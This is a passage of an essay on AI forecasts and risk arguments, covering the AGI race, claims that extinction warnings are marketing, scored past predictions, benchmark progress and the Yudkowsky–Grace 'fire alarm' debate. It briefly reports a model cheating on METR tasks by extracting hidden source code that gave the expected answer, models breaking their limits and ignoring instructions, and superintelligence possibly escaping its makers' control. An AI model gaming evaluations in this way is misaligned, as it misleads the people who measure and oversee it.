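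China may not be racing toward AGI. Its main AI strategy is to use AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubted that a race to AGI was under way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and feared that American policy might provoke it into racing. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

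If they are right, years of talk about decisive power have not persuaded Beijing, which suggests that such talk doesn't reliably start a race. The effect of a warning depends heavily on its content. A government has a reason to hurry if it hears that the first to build advanced AI will rule the world, but not if it hears that whoever builds it may lose control of it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, its rivals would have a strong motive to attack before it was finished, and a system that powerful might also escape its makers' control.

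### Would it have happened anyway?

Google, Facebook and Baidu all had large AI laboratories before OpenAI existed. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and by 2021 Google had a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, which it did not release to the public. It seems very likely that somebody would have built today's models even if nobody had worried about extinction.

That still leaves open how much sooner they came. ChatGPT may well explain the surge of investment after 2022, as Swoboda and colleagues argue, but fear had helped to create OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, so the two causes were not independent. Google announced its own public chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. It evidently had most of the technology already, and a competitor pushed the company to use it. I can't give a precise figure for the acceleration, but a few years seems more plausible than a few decades.

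Founders who feared AI may also have brought safety practices that purely commercial founders would have lacked. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop learning from human preferences, and Anthropic published a policy on dangerous capabilities before its main rivals did. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who had opposed commercialising AI in 2019, wrote that Altman's record on safety was far from perfect but "way better than most alternatives". He also disclosed that he stood to gain financially from working at OpenAI (Achiam, 2023).

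But fear doesn't guarantee caution. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its rivals usually published, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. Businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, Amodei has said, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If so, competitors would have had to work on control to make sales, even if they weren't afraid.

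Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Early investors' records would show whether they invested in AGI because of the warnings or because of results such as those in image recognition. Researchers could also compare companies of similar size with and without safety-minded founders, and check whether practices changed when those founders left. The comparison would have to cover the period before regulators or customers demanded safety measures, because after that every company has a reason to look careful.

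### Are the warnings marketing?

The simplest version of the charge is that executives exaggerate the danger to sell the product. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), in *Fortune*, makes much the same case. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, reposted by the AI Now Institute, argued that the image of all-powerful AI encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) notes almost the opposite advantage, that fear can lead to licences and other expensive rules that only large companies can afford.

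Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 was an unusually good test of how investors respond to such warnings. The company said in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It devoted about 80 of the 261 pages to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of 277, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Peck had already called the prospect of apocalypse "surprisingly bullish" in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026).

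But the warnings do not seem to have raised the price. In early October, after the press had reported the warnings, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates when they saw more of its finances, and again when technology shares fell, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Investors apparently cared about earnings and mostly ignored the warnings about extinction. Warnings in a prospectus are also weak evidence of salesmanship, since companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such lists are common.

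Actions that lose a company money are better evidence of sincerity than words. In 2026 OpenAI gave up revenue by pausing some training and holding back a new model that had done badly in safety tests. Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its stock market listing amid the safety problems, the Los Angeles Times reported, though by November the company was reportedly considering 2027. These acts count against the idea that the warnings are only marketing, since a company with that aim would be expected to talk about danger and keep selling. They don't prove that executives fear extinction, because a model that ignores its instructions also brings lawsuits and drives away customers. Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of its AI research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, which is not much for a danger of this size.

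Executives can be frightened and also benefit from saying so. Kirsten Korosec of TechCrunch took this view in a discussion reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？*, 2026). She thought many of them were sincerely worried, but that each story of a model breaking its limits also advertised how capable it was. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents looked less like polished publicity than like signs that companies had not mastered their own models.

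Private records could reveal more about motives than either the warnings or the pauses. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that releasing a small model openly would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison reproduced the email, which came from the Musk trial. A similar email about the commercial value of frightening people would greatly strengthen the charge that the warnings are marketing.

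The charge is weakest against people who lose something by speaking out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Two months later, Anthropic's Nasdaq listing made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper and left Amodei and his six co-founders with shares worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

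## How the forecasts behind each view have turned out

Much of the 2017 dispute was about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Brooks, Ng and Oren Etzioni thought it was too far off to guide policy, and Musk thought it was coming fast. Most of the dates researchers gave for AGI are in the 2040s or later, so nobody can check them yet. But people also made many narrower forecasts, about essays, laundry, taxis and poker, and a good number of their dates have passed.

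### What researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey, conducted in May and June 2016, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

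A smaller group answered a slightly different question, about when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2138, 122 years away. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Perhaps some respondents pictured jobs such as priest or judge, which many people want a human to hold, but the question was only whether someone could build machines to do the work. It seems likelier that few respondents had a settled forecast and that each wording brought different examples to mind. In 2017, people could truthfully cite the same survey as predicting full automation in 2061 or in the 22nd century, depending on whether they wanted to play the danger up or down.

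Other details suggest guesswork. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years. For those whose first degree was from North America, the figure was 74 years. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. Respondents also thought their own job would be among the last to be automated. Depending on the region, they expected machines to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years, surgeons in 31 to 46, and AI researchers in 80 to 124.

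The survey is more useful for its 32 narrower milestones, because many of those dates have now passed:

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, though not at that event |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Slow demonstrations only |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
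| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not reached |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless runs on a few routes in Texas since 2025 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Not reached |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 |

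Researchers' forecasts were roughly right about games, a few years too cautious about essays and code, and about 25 years too cautious about competition mathematics. They were too optimistic about robots' hands. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noted in the 1980s that it is easier to give machines adult reasoning than the physical skills of a one-year-old, so the direction of the errors was familiar, though their size was not. Averaging hundreds of expert opinions did not remove them.

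For a long time, surveys before and after this one gave similar dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that in 1972 Donald Michie asked people at a London lecture series when machines would reach human level. Most said in 50 years or more, which was correct. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), respondents gave an even chance of this around 2040 to 2050. Toby Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of those 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI and might favour early dates. His own, broader sample of AI experts said 2061 and his roboticists said 2065, according to Grace and colleagues, while non-experts said 2039.

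*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Among those who had also taken part in 2016, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2022 round also gave 2060, but the 2023 round gave 2047. Between those two rounds, the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116, so the two wordings of the question still gave dates 69 years apart.

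ChatGPT came out between those two rounds. The language models behind it had been improving steadily for several years while the forecasts barely changed, so many researchers seem to have underrated that progress until they could try the product. Even the 2024 round came too early to reflect the models of 2025 and 2026.

### The two-year question

In his October 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described a conference panel on which well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had talked about AGI.

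One answer was Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The program has to work out what "it" refers to, and if "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. At the time, programs got 50 to 60 per cent right, little better than tossing a coin, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80 or 90 per cent within two years. The forecast was right by only a few months, as the best result was about 70 per cent in early 2019 and about 90 per cent by the end of that year.

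The other answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. That forecast held easily. In early 2026 the robot maker Figure released a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, but the company chose the kitchen, and nobody sells a robot that does this reliably in ordinary homes.

Both panellists were therefore right, and Yudkowsky's critics can fairly count that in their favour. But the panellists had mentioned the two problems together, and one was solved within about three years while the other is still mostly unsolved after nine. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that programs had beaten the schemas without acquiring the common sense the test was supposed to measure.

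### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, others "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime".

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared seven more correct ahead of time, leaving 19 open. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help old people wash and get out of bed, or carry a parcel from a van into a house, and he could find no convincing demonstration of either. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American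 cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, was in five in 2025 and hoped to double that in 2026. Electric cars, he had said, would not make up 30 per cent of American sales before 2027, and by his figures they made up under 8.5 per cent in 2025.

This is an impressive record, especially since many readers in 2018 thought him a pessimist. Few other people in the dispute published as many dated predictions or reviewed them every year. But a "no earlier than" forecast is correct even if the event never happens. Brooks's predictions were also mostly about cars, robots and rockets, and few covered programming or mathematics, where progress surprised people.

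He also scores his own predictions, and in 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where a company seems to have delivered what he said would take longer, but in his view hasn't really. Waymo's cars, for example, have no driver, but remote helpers can direct them when they can't handle a situation. He had predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. The new category lets him keep defending that prediction, although anyone who has ridden across San Francisco in a Waymo would probably say it was wrong. He is right that remote helpers cost money and limit how fast the service can grow, but his defence is weaker because the original prediction didn't mention them.

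He also scores himself generously on language models. He predicted that AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. He admits that he had no idea what it would be. But language models are very large neural networks that companies train in much the same way as the image-recognition programs of 2012. That makes them deep learning, so the prediction, taken literally, has not come true yet.

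### Musk's dates

The fairest way to judge Musk's forecasts is by their original wording. In November 2014 he wrote that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" with AI within five years, or ten at most. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. In 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and in 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

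The predictions about cars and superhuman intelligence all failed. The 2014 prediction is too vague to score properly, but advanced AI had not caused anything most people would call a disaster by the end of 2024. His forecast to the governors about self-driving cars will almost certainly fail in 2027.

One of Musk's guesses has held up better. In June 2017, when the press reported that experts expected AI to beat people at everything by about 2060, he replied on Twitter that 2030 to 2040 was more likely. The outcome is still open, but his range now looks more plausible than 2060. Musk saw the direction of AI research better than most researchers did, but his dates for particular products were close to useless.

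### What AI can do now

Some tests that seemed very hard have stayed hard for only months. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

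ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but when the test came out in March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The software around a model can therefore affect its score almost as much as the model itself does.

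METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a measure that stays useful for longer. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. The longer a task takes people, the less often the model succeeds. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The best models' horizon has recently doubled about every four months, a rate that would make it eight times as long after a year.

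The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50 per cent reliability but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. A horizon of five hours therefore does not mean that a model can replace someone for five hours. Cheating also makes horizons hard to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon varied widely depending on how it counted such cases.

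In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When they had to design new tests for AI, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

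This matters because companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and code but hard where nobody can quickly judge an answer. Ramez Naam, who writes about technology, thinks the tests mislead for the same reason. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. In real work, the models could handle only much shorter tasks than forecast. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

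A new test from the research firm SemiAnalysis supports the same conclusion. It gives AI agents up to eight hours for realistic jobs in 11 fields, such as finding the information for a financial task among thousands of files. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the jobs, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered the scores somewhat by stopping some models from attempting work in biology and cybersecurity. A low first score is also weak evidence for the sceptics' view, given what happened with ARC-AGI-3.

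Employment has changed less than the test scores. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread job losses. That gap appeared much sooner than the 50 to 100 years Mnuchin forecast. Still, employment has changed much more slowly than the mathematics scores would suggest, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption.

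### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The 2016 respondents expected that AI research would not be automated for at least 80 years, and gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of overtaking them. In August 2026 METR began an 11-week study of how much Anthropic's models were already helping to build their successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), by the measure Anthropic uses to combine test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers who still ran the work.

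Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out good reasons for caution. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The scores again come from tasks that are easy to check, and unusually slow progress in the earlier period may have made the later period look faster. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

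Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may well be true, but outsiders have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

The result surprised even people who follow AI closely and worry about it more than most, because they had underestimated its speed. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the process behind an intelligence explosion.)

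### Forecasts that still disagree

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model had. The Japanese editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for automating programming and July 2034 for superintelligence.

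The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's date for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. By August the same three forecasters were looking for a better guide than those horizons. They acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knew what horizon length would amount to full automation of programming, or whether any finite length would.

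Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4 per cent to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from the study.

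The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their errors. But their dates moved from 2027 to the 2030s and back in 19 months, which shows that the forecasts are sensitive to each new piece of evidence. The latest change relies most heavily on a study whose best evidence is secret.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, for the first general AI system was October 2032.

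Different definitions explain some disagreements between forecasts, but not the largest one here. The institute counts a system as AGI if it beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is at least as demanding, since it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything, but its forecasters think there is a roughly even chance of reaching it before 2028. The institute's panel answered in April and May, before the summer's test results and METR's study, so its members may have changed their forecasts since. The rest of the gap seems to come from the unsettled question of whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to work that needs judgement.

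The wording of forecasts also still causes problems. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23 per cent chance to very rapid progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario had come closest to what happened. The institute corrected its report after a critic noticed the error, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

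### Speed and danger

People who expected fast progress have forecast mathematics, programming and written language much better than those who thought AI would stay narrow for decades. Brooks has done better than almost anyone on robots, cars and most of the economy. The Obama White House forecast that AI would very probably not match people by 2036, and most of Etzioni's respondents thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Neither forecast has been proved wrong yet, but both look much less likely to hold than they did.

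Russell and Yudkowsky gave few dates, so this is only limited support for their view. The errors in Grace's survey do support their claim that experts' confidence about AGI deserved little weight. But some of the survey's forecasts were too early and others too late, which is also a reason to doubt anyone who is confident about 2027.

Fast progress is also weak evidence about whether advanced AI would be catastrophic. The risk of a catastrophe by a given year is the chance that AGI arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does arrive. Someone who in 2017 gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, should have put the risk at 1 per cent. If the recent results persuade that person to raise the chance of arrival to 80 per cent, the risk becomes 4 per cent. Raising it much further would take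 evidence about whether people can control such systems, and mathematics scores provide almost none.

In 2016, the median researcher surveyed gave a 5 per cent chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. That median stayed at 5 per cent between 2022 and 2023, while the expected date for such machines moved 13 years earlier.

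## Whether a clear warning sign will come in time

Obama expected later generations to see AGI coming and to deal with it then. That plan is reasonable only if people recognise a warning sign at once and it comes early enough for them to prepare. For example, five years' notice would be of little use to a government that needs fifteen years to prepare.

In an October 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no clear warning sign would come. He compared such a sign to a fire alarm, which in his view serves mainly to make it socially acceptable to react to a fire, rather than to inform people that there is one.

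### The smoke-filled room

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors told to stay calm. They also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and in five groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

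If three people each have a 75 per cent chance of reporting smoke and don't influence one another, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent, but someone reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups.

Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look panicky. Each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others are reacting, and the others seem calm for the same reason. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but that it still gets people to leave. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so it becomes common knowledge that people can leave without looking foolish.

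He suggested a test for anyone who thinks a 50 per cent chance of AGI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everyone on Earth gave the same estimate and thought it right to act. If acting then feels much easier, their hesitation came from something other than the estimate.

Later research supports the basic finding but makes it less dramatic. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The average effect was fairly modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. It was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous and when the bystanders were ordinary participants instead of passive actors.

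That is only slightly reassuring about AI, because most of the students who stayed in the room hadn't decided there was a fire. They told Latané and Darley afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. People help more readily once they are sure of the danger, but they disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

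### Why AGI could look distant until it is close

Yudkowsky also argued that even experts would misjudge how near AGI was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he produced one. If people on the verge of success can't see it coming, outsiders have even less chance, because a breakthrough depends on knowledge that only the best-informed group may have. In December 1942, most physicists did not know that a reactor was running under a Chicago sports ground.

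The Fermi story is weaker evidence than it looks. By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Things with a ten per cent chance happen fairly often, so Fermi's forecast wasn't necessarily bad. He also started experiments to find out whether a chain reaction was possible, which suggests people can act on a ten per cent chance without an alarm.

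Yudkowsky had a better argument for doubting researchers' forecasts. He estimated in 2017 that one computer-science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier. But companies pay researchers to work on whatever is still hard, so the work never feels easy. Researchers who forecast from that feeling will say every year that advanced AI is decades away, whether or not that is true.

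Forecasters could fail to warn of AGI even if they made no mistakes. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance each year that somebody makes the last discovery that AGI requires. The expected wait is then 20 years, and it stays at 20 years for as long as nobody makes the discovery. A forecaster who knew these odds exactly would still predict a 20-year wait on the eve of the discovery.

AI research is probably not quite like that. METR's time horizons, for example, have lengthened fairly steadily, so forecasters have a trend to extrapolate. But there is no agreed end point, so they can measure how fast AI is improving without knowing how much further it has to go.

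### Why every sign stays arguable

Yudkowsky claimed that people would always be able to argue about the evidence, not that there would be none. This is partly because nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard for a machine. The first impressive task that a machine masters is likely to be one that was easier than people had thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence. A sceptic can say something similar about each new success, and will often be right.

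Reasonable people can draw very different conclusions from the same event. Two people each give AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and then a machine wins at Go. One thinks such a win is four times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't, and should raise the estimate to 50 per cent. The other thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely, and should move to about 22 per cent. Neither can tell from the match which ratio is right, and Yudkowsky wrote that settling this would take statistics from a thousand Earths.

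He also complained that leading researchers had set standards of proof that only AGI itself could meet. They would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine seemed generally clever to them. He concluded that no sign short of a working AGI would convince everyone.

He also did not expect a warning sign to help much if one came, because he thought an institution that is failing badly now would not become competent at the next shock. American regulation is a partial counterexample, since Congress passed a sensible drug law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, although Congress survived that shock and could learn from it.

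### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, agreed strongly with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with the part about fire alarms.

She pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting among actors stayed put when an alarm rang. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. In another filmed experiment, people waited through the alarm but moved quickly when someone in a safety vest told them to go.

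In a road tunnel experiment, bus passengers stayed in their seats as smoke gathered and a siren sounded. The first of them left only after a recorded voice told them to go to the exit, according to *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*. It seems to have taken an instruction to get them moving, although they knew they were in an evacuation experiment and the first people moved just 14 seconds or so after the siren started.

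Grace thought real alarms work by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and giving cautious people an impersonal reason to leave. In a school or office, an alarm also means that someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. Each of these effects can help a little or a lot, and none requires a moment when everybody agrees. She also noticed a logical problem with Yudkowsky's account. If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, hearing one can't make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

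She also wasn't sure that fear of looking afraid was the right explanation. She guessed that walking out alone would feel about as awkward if hundred-dollar notes were falling past the window. People may just dislike doing anything conspicuous. If so, acting is hardest for the first person and gets easier for each later one, whether or not the alarm is justified.

Her main evidence was that people have become concerned about other dangers without a single event prompting it. The biologists' precautions of the 1970s, for example, began with a few people who worried about recombinant DNA. Concern about the ozone layer grew similarly, and several countries restricted the chemicals that damage it after a scientific report in 1976.

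But the ozone example also supports Yudkowsky. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. The hole was a dramatic, visible sign that probably helped bring about the agreement. Still, Grace's examples show that scientists and governments can take useful steps before such a sign comes.

She ended by advising anyone who thinks AI needs a fire alarm to build one, since it won't appear on its own. That means choosing measurable thresholds in advance, agreeing on what people will do when AI reaches them, and giving somebody the authority to stop a project. An official who writes such a rule years ahead can later act on it without looking frightened.

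### What they still dispute

Grace and Yudkowsky agree that groups tend to react too little, but disagree about whether ordinary argument can correct this. Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as confused as they were until AGI was very close. Grace expected evidence and concern to build up together, though more slowly than they should.

Someone on Yudkowsky's side could reply that the lack of alarms for other dangers is not reassuring. Scientists have argued about climate change for decades, with steadily better evidence, and the world still burns enormous amounts of coal. Grace wrote in a footnote that she suspected society's coordinated response to AI would come too late, so her view of the danger is closer to Yudkowsky's than it first appears.

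Yudkowsky and Grace give individuals quite different advice. Yudkowsky thought people should act despite their uncertainty, since a better moment would probably never come. Grace thought they should keep weighing the evidence, allow for a bias towards staying calm, and make it less embarrassing for others to voice a worry. She did not think someone who sees little evidence of danger should start acting just because no alarm is coming.

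### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 article, Oren Etzioni proposed four warning signs to watch for. He called them "canaries", after the birds that miners once took underground because bad air would kill the birds first. None of the signs had appeared when he wrote. Amazon's Alexa, for example, couldn't tell him what to do about a trophy that was too large for his carry-on bag.

| Etzioni's sign | State in late 2026 |
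|---|---|
| A machine that frames its own learning problems | Mostly absent: agents do research that people set them, but are poor at choosing and designing it |
| Cars that drive as well as people | Partly here: driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, with remote helpers |
| An AI doctor | Partly here: chatbots do well in tests of diagnosis and interviewing, but don't replace doctors |
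| A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Here since ChatGPT |

One sign has clearly appeared, and two others are debatable. Brooks, for instance, still doesn't count Waymo's taxis as fully driverless. Someone who promised in 2020 to start worrying when the signs appeared would now have to decide how many are enough.

Etzioni said the full Turing test, in which a person can't tell a machine from a human in conversation, was no use as an early warning because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to play a character. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone concluded that human-level AI had arrived, and with good reason, since five minutes is short and the model plainly couldn't do many things that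 people can. But Yudkowsky had predicted that people would respond to signs in this way.

The more serious problem is Etzioni's claim that once a warning sign appeared, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. He gave no figure or argument for this. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* agreed that an AI doctor, for example, would mean that human-level AI was not far away, but asked why anyone would wait until then to start this work. It compared waiting to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has begun to spread.

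If AI's ability to hold a conversation counts as the first warning sign, it came in November 2022. Lifland and his colleagues think AI is about as likely as not to be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which would mean about five years' notice. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, which would mean about 28 years' notice. Judging whether the sign came early enough therefore still requires a forecast, even though warning signs were meant to replace forecasts.

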